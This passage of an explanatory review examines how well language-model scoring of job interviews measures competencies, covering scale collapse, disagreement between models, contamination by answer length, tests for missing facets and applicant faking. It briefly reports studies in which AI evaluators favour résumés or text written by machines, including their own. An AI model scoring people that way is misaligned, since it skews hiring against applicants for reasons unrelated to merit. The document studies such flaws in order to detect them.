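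Of 4,600 ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", 14.0% "Leaning No Hire", 8.4% "Hire" and 0.4% "Strong Hire". No model gave "No Hire". Two ratings drawn at random would match 62% of the time. The paper calls this scale collapse, and by its calculation the five-point scale carried about as much information as a two-point scale with both points used equally often.

If strong and weak applicants get the same rating, the score is deficient because it doesn't reflect differences in the construct. But the experiment can't show that this happened, because it used only ten answers, one for each question, all from a popular collection of model answers for interview preparation. Ten decent answers should get similar ratings. A fairer test would include answers that experts had judged poor and outstanding.

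The same design undermines the paper's claim that identical answers received ratings two points apart depending on question type. Each question had its own answer, so a low rating for "Tell me about yourself" may mean that its answer was weak.

The scale itself is still a poor choice for measuring a competency. "Hire" is a decision that depends on the vacancy, the other applicants and the employer's standards as well as on the answer. A scale with behavioural anchors keeps those factors out of a score for adaptability.

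### Disagreement between models and between runs

The nine models' scores for the ten answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of .52. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and a common rule is to draw no conclusions from ratings with an alpha below .67. Two versions of GPT-5.4 ranked the answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of .31, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated at .94. With ten answers, though, a correlation of .31 is compatible with a true value from about −.4 to .8, so the evidence that models differ is stronger than the evidence about which ones differ most.

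A difference in strictness between the two models is easier to establish. On the questions about conflict and tough feedback, GPT-5.4 pro always answered "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4 mini always answered "Leaning Hire". An employer who switched from one model to the other without rechecking the scores would also have changed the standard applied to candidates.

A model can also rate the same answer differently each time, even with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at the minimum. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* reports repeatability as an intraclass correlation, which ranged from .16 to .85 across nine models, with three above .75. This correlation also depends on how much a model's ratings differ between answers, so a developer needs to know how often repeated ratings agree as well. GPT-5.4 mini scored only .34, although all its repeated ratings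 agreed for at least 60% of the answers, because it gave nearly every answer the same rating. Gemini 3 Flash reached .73, although its repeated ratings all agreed for only 20% of the answers, because its ratings of different answers were much further apart.

Averaging several runs is an easy way to reduce this kind of noise. Rubin and Grissom ran each model 50 times on answers they had set aside for the purpose and found that the average stabilized after about ten runs. Averaging removes random error but not any credit the model gives for length, because the answer is equally long in every run.

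Other ways of stabilizing the scores have the same limit. Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, found that structured prompts, particularly ones that had the model verify its own scoring, made scores for ethical reasoning essays more consistent, but a model can consistently reward the wrong thing. Asking the model how confident it is does not help much either. In the Tennessee study, 91% of the confidence ratings for written answers were between .6 and 1.0, and the models tended to report more confidence when they gave higher scores.

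### Whether a rubric fixes the predictors

A rubric based on a job analysis is a written theory of the competency, so a developer who puts it in a prompt can fairly say that theory determined the content. The judges from the previous section can check every anchor against the definition, and they would see immediately if revising a plan was missing. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* goes further by basing its scoring on Funder's account of how behavioural cues lead to accurate judgments. Human rating also offers a precedent, since psychologists accept trained raters' scores on the strength of the definition, the anchors and the training, even though nobody lists the predictors those raters use.

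One objection to scoring with a prompted language model is that a rubric specifies what to score but does not limit what the model bases the score on. Singhania's team at Aspiring Minds could restrict their model to facial movements that specialists had approved. A developer who prompts a model cannot control how it uses the transcript in this way.

Two results fit the objection. If the rubric determined what counted, different models using the same rubric should have agreed with the raters about equally well, but in the mini-interview study their agreement ranged from .43 to .62. The model's agreement fell by less than a fifth with the generic essay rubric, so much of the scoring didn't depend on the detailed descriptions. Neither result is conclusive. Trained people using the same anchors also disagree, and the model may have applied much the same standards to the essays without having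 them spelled out.

*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* scored 133 people's conversations with a chatbot about their vocational interests for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence, which the chatbot's questions were not designed to bring out. The scores for personality and intellect were about as valid as scores from conversations on relevant questions, but those for emotional intelligence were not. The topic may have hardly mattered for personality and intellect because they show in whatever people talk about, or because the scores rest on general features such as vocabulary. If a model gave a confident adaptability score to an applicant who never mentioned a change at work, only the second explanation would be plausible, because the applicant would have given no evidence of having handled one.

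A developer can also introduce contamination through the prompt. One of the prompts in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* encouraged the model to reason about emotional tone and linguistic markers before it gave a score. That instruction is defensible for scoring personality, but in a prompt for scoring past adaptability, it would direct the model to how applicants talk instead of what they did.

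Human raters are a weaker precedent for scoring with a language model than they seem. A panel can dilute one member's scoring tendencies, but a single model applies its own tendencies to every applicant at every employer that uses it.

Asking the model to quote evidence from the transcript before it gives a score keeps the scoring closer to the rubric. Simple code can check that the quotes appear in the transcript, but the model may still have based its score on something else. The readable features described in the previous section are a stricter design because the model only answers yes-or-no questions and a fixed formula calculates the score. A candidate's fluency is less likely to change a yes-or-no answer than to raise a score from 3 to 4.

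The rubric specifies what the developer meant to measure, but the claim that the model measures it remains a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by altering an answer and scoring it again, or by scoring an answer unrelated to the competency. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* used the second method, adding a neutral question to an interview about four competencies.

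## Testing a score for contamination

The simplest test for contamination is to correlate the scores with the suspected contaminant. Common ones include the length of an answer, the speaking rate, the sound quality of the recording and the share of words that speech recognition got wrong, which can differ between groups. A correlation with length proves little by itself, because a good answer about adapting to change may need more words than a poor one. Developers therefore also correlate length with human ratings of the same answers. If length correlates more strongly with the machine's scores than with the ratings, the model probably rewards length more than the raters did.

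Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, take the idea from essay marking. Human markers' scores on the TOEFL, a test of English, correlate with essay length, but Educational Testing Service has repeatedly redesigned its scoring models to reduce its influence, so that scores would not merely reflect how much people wrote.

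### Counting words in role-plays

Hickman and colleagues applied the test to an assessment centre, where candidates act out work situations and trained assessors rate them. Ninety-six MBA students each did 18 role-plays of about three minutes, in English. In one, a police inspector was angry that the plans for an event broke safety rules. In another, a colleague close to burnout was thinking of resigning. The role player, and other assessors who watched recordings, rated each performance from 1 to 9 using a short checklist of effective and ineffective behaviour. The scoring follows the same steps as in an interview.

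The team trained ten kinds of model for each role-play and tested each one on students left out of its training. One kind used only the word count and its square, so it had no information about what a student said beyond its length. The others used dictionary categories, counts of words and two-word phrases, embeddings, or combinations of these. The table shows averages over the 18 role-plays for six of the ten. The human ratings correlated .44 with word count.

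| Input to the model | Convergence with human ratings | Correlation of scores with word count | Convergence with length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count only | .38 | .88 | −.02 |
| DistilBERT embeddings | .42 | .73 | .16 |
| Dictionary, phrase counts and DistilBERT embeddings | .44 | .69 | .21 |
| Phrase counts | .37 | .45 | .21 |
| Sentence embeddings | .32 | .18 | .27 |
| Phrase counts and sentence embeddings | .41 | .38 | .29 |

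On convergence alone, a model that did not use the content of what the students said did almost as well as the best model. It did better than the model in the last row in 8 of the 18 role-plays. When the researchers averaged each student's scores over all the role-plays, both models converged at .77 with the average human ratings. Averaging does not remove the effect of length, because a talkative student is probably talkative in most of the role-plays.

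The models differ much more in the second column of figures. Scores from DistilBERT, a small language model, correlated .73 with word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings, and Hickman and colleagues concluded that length had contaminated the DistilBERT scores. The correlation for the model in the last row was below .44. It is hard to know in advance which embeddings will reflect length. DistilBERT and RoBERTa, another language model, both embedded a student's whole speech in a role-play, but the RoBERTa scores correlated only .08 with word count.

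The last column estimates how well the scores would converge with the ratings among students who spoke for equally long. Hickman and colleagues did not report this figure, but the standard formula for a partial correlation gives it from the averages. Let *a* be the convergence, *b* the correlation of the scores with length and *c* the correlation of the ratings with length. The partial correlation is

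(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

For the word-count model, the partial correlation is (.38 − .88 × .44) / √((1 − .88²)(1 − .44²)), or −.007/.427, which is −.02. For DistilBERT it is .099/.614, or .16, and for phrase counts with sentence embeddings it is .243/.831, or .29. Among the ten models, DistilBERT falls from second to eighth, and sentence embeddings alone rise from seventh to second. These values are approximate because the formula should be applied to each role-play separately and the results then averaged. With 96 students, the difference between .27 and .29 is not meaningful.

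Hickman and colleagues picked the model in the last row after seeing the results of all ten on the same students, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller in a new group. They advise against deploying models trained on so few people.

### When length is evidence

Holding length constant can also remove variation that belongs in the score. An applicant who describes an early sign of the change, its effects, the new plan and a later revision will usually need more words than one who describes only the sign. Some of the credit for length in the role-plays was probably deserved too. In two of them, words of assent such as "yeah" and "okay" were associated with low machine scores, and a student who only agrees with an angry colleague does little to solve the problem.

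Suppose that answer length correlates .44 with the skill, purely because fuller answers hold more evidence. If a developer statistically removes everything a perfect score shares with length, the correction makes the score deficient, lowering its correlation with the skill from 1.00 to √(1 − .44²), or .90.

Comparing the machine's scores with the raters' has the opposite weakness, since it only detects contamination that the model adds. In the two-facet example from the first section, the raters' scores equal C1 + C2 + L, where L is length, so they correlate 1/√3, or .58, with length. A model that reproduces those scores exactly has the same correlation with length, so it passes the test even though a third of the variance in its scores is contamination.

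An outside measure can help decide how much of the link with length is relevant. Amazon's comparison of word count with managers' ratings was one such check. In the role-play study, instructors rated the students' performance on the MBA course seven months later. Hickman and colleagues found that their chosen model's overall scores correlated .47 with those ratings, compared with .53 for the role players' scores. Running the same check on the word-count model would have shown whether students who talked more did better on the course.

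### The gap between machine and human scores

A developer can also measure contamination in points on the rating scale. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase their requests. It subtracts the human rating of each answer from the machine's and regresses the difference on the answer's length. Its data are simulated with a built-in reward for length, so it illustrates the method and is not evidence about real models.

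In those data, answers averaged 31 words with a standard deviation of 9.5. For each standard deviation of length, the machine's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human rating. At that rate, an answer 41 words longer would gain about one undeserved point. Length explained 20% of the variance in the difference between the machine's scores and the human ratings. It correlated .56 with the machine's scores and .38 with the human ratings.

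The tutorial's earlier checks on reliability and agreement had not detected the effect of length. Length even made the machine look better at telling people apart, because the same people got the undeserved points each time. Consistent scoring therefore does not always protect applicants. Campion (2025) argues in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* that machine scoring prevents measurement bias because it treats every candidate in exactly the same way, though he accepts that a model will reflect any bias in its training data. A model that gives a point for every 41 extra words also treats every candidate in the same way, but its scores are still contaminated by length.

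The regression needs both sets of scores to have the same mean and spread. If the machine spreads its scores more widely than the raters do, it will score good answers higher than they do and poor answers lower. Good answers tend to be longer, so the difference between machine and rater scores will rise with length even if the machine gives no credit for length. With the means and spreads matched, the slope equals the difference between the two correlations with length, .56 − .38, or .18 of a standard deviation.

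The tutorial suggests telling the model in the prompt to ignore length, calibrating its scores against a human-rated sample, or controlling for length in later analyses. It advises repeating the checks after any of these changes.

### Editing answers and scoring them again

Developers can test for contamination without using human ratings as the standard. They edit an answer to change its length or style but not its evidence about the competency, then score it again. If adding three empty sentences to the answer from the applicant who spotted the problem with the stock codes raises her score by half a point, length is affecting the score, even if human raters also favor long answers.

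The two-facet example shows what this adds. Suppose that a developer lengthens every answer by one standard deviation without adding any substance:

| Score | Correlation with length (human ratings: .58) | Change in score after lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| C1 + C2 | .00 | 0 |
| C1 + C2 + L | .58 | +1 |
| C1 + L | .71 | +1 |

The correlation test only catches the last score, while the edits catch both contaminated ones.

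*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* is the most thorough example, and it found that one system was robust to padding and misspelling. Students read about or watched a difficult situation, such as two friends arguing over how to run a group project, and wrote what they or the people in it should do. The system used language models of the GPT-5 generation to extract features from each answer, then used ordinary regression, trained on human ratings, to turn the features into a score from 1 to 5. Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan, who work for the company that administers the test, chose 545 answers from across the range of scores and edited each in several ways.

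| Edit | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the competency | 62 | 3.09 |
| Add a restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| Rewrite in very simple language | 42 | 2.89 |
| Rewrite in complex language | 49 | 3.22 |

Empty additions did not raise the score, and repetition lowered it. This differs markedly from older systems. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier essay scorer that added an average of 0.93 points, on a six-point scale, when an essay was repeated in full.

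The stock sentence raised scores slightly, by an average of 0.17 points. It also narrowed their standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. The average gain would matter little in a ranking, but it could matter near a low pass mark. Because the sentence describes a way of behaving, some credit for it may be fair the first time a student thinks of it, but that credit is harder to defend when applicants have memorised the sentence.

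Walsh and Ivan call the effect of language level very small or negligible for versions of the answers up to about six school grades apart. Across all the rewrites, though, the average score tended to rise with the complexity of the language, from 2.89 at a third-grade reading level to 3.22 at a thirteenth-grade level. Part of this 0.33-point difference may reflect lost content, because the simplest versions were on average 12 words shorter than the originals. Some of it may also be noise, because the average score rose by 0.10 when Walsh and Ivan randomly altered 10% of the characters in the answers, and random errors are unlikely to improve an answer about teamwork.

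Developers therefore need to score the unedited answers twice as a control. They should also report how much individual scores changed, since the average change could be zero even if half the applicants gained a point and the other half lost one.

In another experiment, they paired each answer with the wrong question. The average score fell to 1.69 when the question concerned a different competency, but only to 2.38 when it concerned the same one. The higher average is not necessarily a fault, because an answer about settling one dispute can show collaboration even if the question was about another. The lower average is more revealing, because only 35% of those answers received the minimum score of 1. The rest got some credit for a competency that their original question had not asked about. Some of the answers may have shown that competency anyway, but some of the credit may have come from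 general features of a good answer.

These results apply to one design, in which the language models only looked for listed features. An employer whose prompt asks directly for a rating would have to repeat the experiments.

Edits also have to preserve an answer's substance. A language model that rewrites "I rang the warehouse" as "I proactively consulted stakeholders" changes the style but may also make the applicant sound more alert. Developers can ask judges who do not know which version is which to list the evidence for noticing and adjusting in each, and discard pairs whose lists differ. The edits test only for contaminants that someone has thought of.

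### Adding a neutral question

A neutral question can reveal contaminants that nobody has identified. To test a score for adaptability, for example, the interviewer adds a question that gives applicants no chance to show adaptability, such as "Describe the building you live in", and the machine scores the answer as usual. Since the answer contains no evidence of adaptability, applicants who score well on it must do so for other reasons, such as fluency, vocabulary or length.

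In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to a neutral question and to 12 interview questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. A language model scored the answers on an 11-point scale. The scores for the four competencies correlated substantially with one another and with the score on the neutral question. The study attributes much of this correlation to "common method variance", which is variation that comes from how something is measured rather than from what is measured.

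The researchers then statistically removed the neutral score from each of the other scores and looked for groups of questions that still varied together. They found three groups, one for communication and leadership, one for collaboration and one for critical thinking. People's scores on the communication and leadership group were mainly associated with open-mindedness, their collaboration scores with conscientiousness and their critical thinking scores with verbal reasoning. The researchers took this as support for the validity of the scores beyond a general tendency in how people respond.

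That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Even a written answer about a building shows something about communication, so removing the neutral score may also have removed part of what the communication questions should measure. The link between critical thinking and verbal reasoning could be a real relationship or a remaining effect of writing skill on the scores. The analysis also forced the three groups to be uncorrelated, so it cannot show how much they still overlapped. Finally, 117 people is a small sample for separating four competencies.

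Controlling for the score on a single neutral question also removes only part of the contamination. Suppose the score on each competency question is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the competency, a general style of answering, and random error. Scores on two unrelated competencies should not correlate, but the shared style makes them correlate 1/3, or .33. The neutral score consists of only style and random error, so it correlates 1/√(3 × 2), or .41, with each of the others. Holding the neutral score constant lowers the correlation between the two competency scores from .33 to .20, and using the average of three neutral questions instead would lower it to .11. The correlation would reach zero only if the neutral score measured style without error.

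Three extra neutral questions take up applicants' time, so developers may prefer to ask them only while building the system, with volunteers.

### Correlations within and between competencies

Another test uses data that most interviews already contain. If two questions are about adaptability and two are about teamwork, scores on the adaptability questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the teamwork questions. Psychologists call this evidence of discriminant validity.

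In the three-part example, two answers about the same competency share the competency and the style, so their scores correlate 2/3, or .67. Two answers about different competencies share only style, so their scores correlate .33. If style earned no credit, these correlations would be .50 and zero. Contamination therefore raises both correlations, and a developer who reports only how consistent the adaptability scores are will mistake the rise from .50 to .67 for an improvement.

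Real competencies overlap, which makes the test harder to interpret. If adaptability and teamwork correlate .30, their scores would correlate .15 without credit for style and .43 with it. A developer who finds .43 does not know how much of it comes from the competencies. Human ratings give some guidance, but ratings of different competencies can also correlate too highly, and at Amazon the models probably added to the overlap in the raters' scores. The check is just as necessary for general-purpose models, such as those HireVue designed to work across jobs and organisations, described in *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*.

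Evaluators can also compare each machine score with the human ratings of every competency. For example, the machine's adaptability score should correlate more strongly with raters' adaptability scores than with their teamwork scores. The positive emotion score at Aspiring Minds failed this test.

### Applicants who manage the impression they make

Applicants can also contaminate a score themselves. Psychologists call the tactics people use to control how others see them "impression management." *To Fake or Not to Fake* lists job interview examples, including exaggerating or inventing qualifications, flattering the interviewer and lying about past failures. The tactics differ in honesty, but when a false story about adapting to change earns a high rating, the score reflects the applicant's willingness and ability to invent it. Campion cites research that more capable candidates are less likely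 to fake, but better at it when they do.

None of the tests above will detect an invented story, because its text can contain all the right evidence. A rater reading a transcript has much the same difficulty. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, an article about research by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues, reports that human evaluators gave lower scores to applicants who exaggerated, while an AI evaluator scored them as highly as earnest ones. If that holds for other systems, replacing interviewers with software removes a partial check on exaggeration. *Comparing Job Applicant Deception in Asynchronous vs. Synchronous Video Interviews* describes people's accuracy in recognising deceptive tactics as limited.

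Applicants may also behave differently when they know a machine is judging them. Many do know, because laws in the European Union and New York City require disclosure. According to PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026), these applicants hide their feelings and present themselves as more analytical. In a simulation, more than a quarter of the people who passed a strict cutoff under machine assessment would have failed it under human assessment.

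That figure needs a baseline, because some people move into or out of the accepted group whenever an employer measures them twice. Suppose an employer accepts the top 10% and gives everyone two interviews whose scores correlate .90, which is far better than most interviews achieve. About 31% of those who pass the first will fail the second, even though nothing about the assessor has changed. The shift in behaviour still matters for validity if applicants differ in what they believe a machine rewards. An applicant who expects it to reward analysis may describe the calculations behind the new delivery schedule and leave out the worried driver who first alerted her to the problem. Her score for noticing then depends partly on her beliefs about the software.

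Researchers disagree about whether telling applicants more about an assessment makes them answer more or less strategically. *AI assessment changes human behavior* argues that people are most likely to adapt strategically when they know, or think they know, what will earn a high rating. If so, publishing the criteria invites tailored answers. Lakhiwal and colleagues found that applicants who received an explanation of the evaluation exaggerated less. Both may be right, because an explanation can correct a mistaken guess about what the software rewards. The effect probably depends on what the employer explains. Telling applicants that the software scores the content of their answers, not their facial expressions, removes a reason to put on a performance, but showing them the top anchor of the rating scale tells them what to invent.

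### Answers written by AI

Applicants no longer need to be good at inventing stories, since a chatbot can supply one. Peh and colleagues propose a measure that helps here, although they developed it for tests that allow AI. The "AI floor" of a question is the success rate of someone who submits the AI's output unchanged. If the floor is *c* and an applicant has a probability *P* of passing the question, the information the question gives about that applicant is multiplied by 1 − *c*/*P*. With a floor of .50 and a probability of .80, the question retains 37.5% of its information.

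A developer can estimate the floor of an interview question by having a chatbot answer it many times, scoring the answers and comparing the scores with those of real applicants. Peh and colleagues stress that the estimate must use the strongest low-effort strategy rather than the simplest. For an interview, that could mean giving the chatbot the job advertisement and the applicant's CV as well as the question. They also recommend repeating the estimate whenever the AI model changes. In their own tests of the grading, 1 in 155 candidates who simply copied the AI's output reached the passing standard, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Those tasks were designed to resist copying, unlike the usual interview question about a past experience.

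The reassurances for employers are weak. HireVue's *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025) reports that ChatGPT generally scored in the poor to intermediate range on the company's assessments and did not beat the best candidates. But the company tested GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old when the paper appeared, so the result is weak evidence about the chatbots that applicants use now. In Campion's experience, applicants who rely on AI-written answers do not score well enough to be hired, because the answers are generic. He adds that he saw this in hiring for highly skilled jobs with few places. For less skilled jobs, he says, such answers may be good enough to hide serious weaknesses, including poor basic language skills. He also thinks that nobody can identify AI-written answers by reading them, which makes it hard to know how many went unnoticed among the high scorers.

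A language model used as a scorer may also prefer text written by a machine. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models used as evaluators consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. Larger models showed a stronger preference. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) argues that such preferences are independent of candidate quality. If so, part of an applicant's score depends on which writing tool they chose.

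Researchers disagree about whether each model favours its own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines results on "AI-AI bias" and concludes that models share a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. An employer can reduce a model's bias towards its own text by scoring with several models from different companies, but adding models will not help if they all prefer machine-written text.

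Interview answers may behave differently from résumés, and the editing experiments of Walsh and Ivan offer some indirect evidence. They used GPT-5 mini to rewrite students' answers at different reading levels, and the scoring system used models of the same generation. Rewrites close to the original reading level averaged 3.08 and 3.10, against 3.11 for the students' originals. A preference for the model's own prose should have raised the rewrites' scores. The preference may be absent because the models only extracted features and a regression produced the score.

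A developer can run the same experiment on an interview by having a chatbot polish the wording of real answers without adding facts. If the polished answers score higher, the system rewards applicants for using a chatbot, even when their stories are true.

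## Testing a score for deficiency

A developer who suspects that longer answers get higher scores can correlate word count with the score, as Hickman and colleagues did for their role-plays. Deficiency is harder to test. If a scoring system ignores how well applicants revise a plan, the developer has no measure of that skill to correlate with the score. A judges' grid of facets and predictors can reveal a facet that no predictor covers, but a facet that has a predictor may still have no effect on the score.

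Developers can test whether a score misses part of the construct by changing the evidence for one facet and seeing whether the score moves. They can also check how much of the variation in human ratings, or in later job performance, the score leaves unexplained.

### Removing one facet from an answer

The most direct test is to edit the evidence for one facet out of an answer and score the answer again. Take the applicant who spotted that the old stock codes would no longer match and rewrote the delivery schedule. On the anchored scale for warehouse supervisors, edited versions of her answer should earn these ratings:

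| Version of her answer | Noticing | Adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves out how she learned about the stock codes | No evidence | 4 |
| Her manager tells her that the codes will not match | 3 | 4 |
| Leaves out the new delivery schedule | 5 | No evidence |

A system that ignores noticing will give the first three versions the same score.

Cutting evidence from the answer also shortens it, so a lower score might reflect length. The developer can replace the cut text with a sentence of the same length that has no bearing on adaptability, such as one about where the software came from. An edit meant to change one facet can also change another. If the applicant had learned of the mismatch only after it caused a problem, which earns a 1 for noticing, she could not have rewritten the schedule before the first lorry went out.

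Traces of the removed facet can survive elsewhere. For example, "I changed the schedule because of the codes" still implies that she had noticed something. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, where they removed facts from doctors' notes to test whether language models would find the gaps. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. A checking panel rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

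A test that removes all the relevant content is much easier to pass than one that removes a single facet. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, scores fell sharply, but that does not show that their system would respond to the loss of one facet.

### What language models overlook

Facet removal matters most for prompted models, because language models are better at judging what a text contains than at noticing what it lacks. Fox and colleagues compared flawed notes with correct versions, using eight designs of model judge. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models also detect omitted text poorly outside medicine, and that the task gets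 harder when less is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges performed close to chance at telling complete from incomplete medical answers on one of the datasets.

Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text for the model to cite. Rewording the prompt, asking for a score instead of a verdict and averaging eight answers hardly helped. Listing the facts that the consultation had established and checking the note for each one did help. The more sensitive of their two methods flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the notes with an omission. Most of their judges had no allowance for reasoning before they answered, but the more sensitive method did, so part of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

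An interview scorer has an advantage here because the parts of the competency are the same for every applicant. The developer can list them once and have the model check each answer for an early sign of the change, its effects, a new plan and a later revision.

A model may fail to apply criteria even when they are explicit. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,500 tasks with expert-written criteria, prepared a response to each that met every criterion, and then made the smallest edit that would break one of them. Two models identified the broken criterion without wrongly marking any other in 27% and 34% of cases. The rates rose to 31% and 37% when each criterion came with the broader headings it belonged to. The standard is strict because a judge who is right about each of ten criteria 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

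Qian and colleagues had the models look first for problems under the broad headings and check the details only where they suspected one. This shortcut made the results slightly worse, because a model that wrongly found no problem under a heading missed every fault there. When scoring an interview, it is therefore safer to ask about a later revision even if the model has already judged the applicant's planning to be good.

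Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested complete reversals of the evidence with 493 pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 38% of the pairs, but another small model had written the answers, so some pairs may not have differed as intended. They also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer the same, and the verdict changed in 17% or 32% of cases, depending on which model had produced the answers. Developers can easily run a similar test by swapping the anchors for 1 and 5 in the prompt. If the ratings stay the same, the model is not using the anchors.

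### Pairs with a known difference

Developers can also create pairs of applicants in which one is designed to be better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with résumés in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job advertisements, had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each, and generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose.

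The table shows how often four of the nine chose the better résumé. Each range gives the figures for résumés generated by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern of results is more useful than the ranking. A single missing qualification was the hardest difference to detect, and a single missing facet may be hard to detect for the same reason. For most of the models, about nine in ten errors were refusals to choose, not choices of the weaker résumé. The models did slightly worse when the résumés differed in soft skills (81%) than in education (85%), which is a reason for caution when scoring adaptability.

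The test needs pairs of equally qualified applicants as a control. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B chose the better résumé 96% of the time, but it declined to choose between equally qualified applicants only 37% of the time. Some of its success may come from a tendency to pick one applicant even when the two are equally qualified.

Castleman and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient. The rate of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés, and the method treats every qualification as equally important. An average can also hide the fault the test is meant to find. Suppose a developer builds pairs of interview answers, each pair differing in one of the four parts of adaptability. If the system always favours the fuller answer for three parts but guesses on the fourth, it will be right 87.5% of the time. Because that average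 looks respectable, the developer should report the result for each part separately.

### How close convergence comes to its ceiling

Random error in the ratings limits how strongly any score can correlate with them. As with Amazon's model, the limit is the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a reliability of .64 allows a correlation of at most .80. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses the same formula for automated scoring of second-language speech.

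Suppose convergence is .60 and the ceiling is .80. Dividing .60 by .80 gives .75, which estimates the score's correlation with the reliable part of the ratings. The square of .75 is .56, so the score accounts for about 56% of the reliable variation and leaves 44% unexplained.

Deficiency is only one possible reason for the gap. The table reuses the earlier example of noticing (C1), adjusting (C2) and answer length (L), and the ratings always have a reliability of .64.

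| Score | Reliable part of the ratings | Convergence | Reliable variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C1 + C2 | .57 | 50% |
| C1 + C2 + random error (variance 2) | C1 + C2 | .57 | 50% |
| C1 + C2 + L | C1 + C2 | .65 | 67% |
| C1 + C2 | C1 + C2 + L | .65 | 67% |
| C1 | C1 | .80 | 100% |

The score in the fourth row falls below the ceiling but has no fault, because the unexplained part is the raters' credit for length. The score in the last row misses half of adaptability but still reaches the ceiling, because the raters missed the same half. Comparing a score with the ceiling is therefore not enough to tell whether it is deficient.

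The first two rows look identical, but a developer can tell them apart by interviewing the same people twice. The score in the first row is perfectly repeatable in this simplified example. The score in the second has a reliability of only .50, and correcting for this unreliability as well raises its correlation with the reliable part of the ratings from .71 to 1.00.

The result also depends on a good estimate of the raters' reliability. Amazon's model for interpersonal adaptability, which converged at .68, explains 49% of the reliable variation if the ratings' reliability is about .94, as reported, but 66% if it is about .7, which is more likely.

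*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a related measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). PRMSE also estimates how much of the variance in people's true scores the machine explains, but it is lower when the machine's scale is off. In the example with a corrected correlation of .75, PRMSE is at most .56. It falls to .50 if the machine's scores are as spread out as the true scores, and to .25 if they are also half a standard deviation too high on average. Neither drop is caused by a missing facet, so the corrected correlation is the better guide to deficiency.

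A score can agree with the standard better than a single human rater would and still miss much of the reliable variation in it. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the correlation expected from a scorer as noisy as one human rater, which is the square root of the single rater's reliability times the reliability of the ratings used as the standard. If the average of four raters has a reliability of .64, one rater has a reliability of about .31, and the expected correlation is √(.31 × .64), or .44. A machine score that correlates .60 with the average exceeds this but leaves 44% of the reliable variation unexplained.

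### Whether human ratings add to the prediction of performance

The developer can check the machine score against job performance, which is measured outside the interview. The developer predicts performance from the machine score alone, then from the machine score and the human ratings together. If the second prediction is clearly better, the ratings contain relevant information that the score lacks.

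Let *m* be the machine score's correlation with performance, *h* the ratings' correlation with performance and *c* the convergence between the two. Together they explain this share of the variance in performance:

(*m*² + *h*² − 2*mhc*) / (1 − *c*²)

If *m* is .35, *h* is .40 and *c* is .57, the machine score explains 12% of the variance in performance, and the machine and human scores together explain 18%. If C1 + C2 correlates .50 with performance, these figures could come from either the first score in the table above, which leaves out planning, or the second, which covers both facets but is noisy. As with the ceiling, the developer therefore needs to know how repeatable the machine score is before concluding that a facet is missing.

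A finding that the ratings add nothing is also ambiguous. The machine score may be complete, the raters may have overlooked the same facet, or the sample may be too small. At Amazon, the average machine score and the average human rating predicted performance almost equally well (.12 and .13). If the two averages correlated at about .70, adding the ratings would explain only another 0.4% of the variance in performance. A study would need roughly 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and the Amazon sample had 290.

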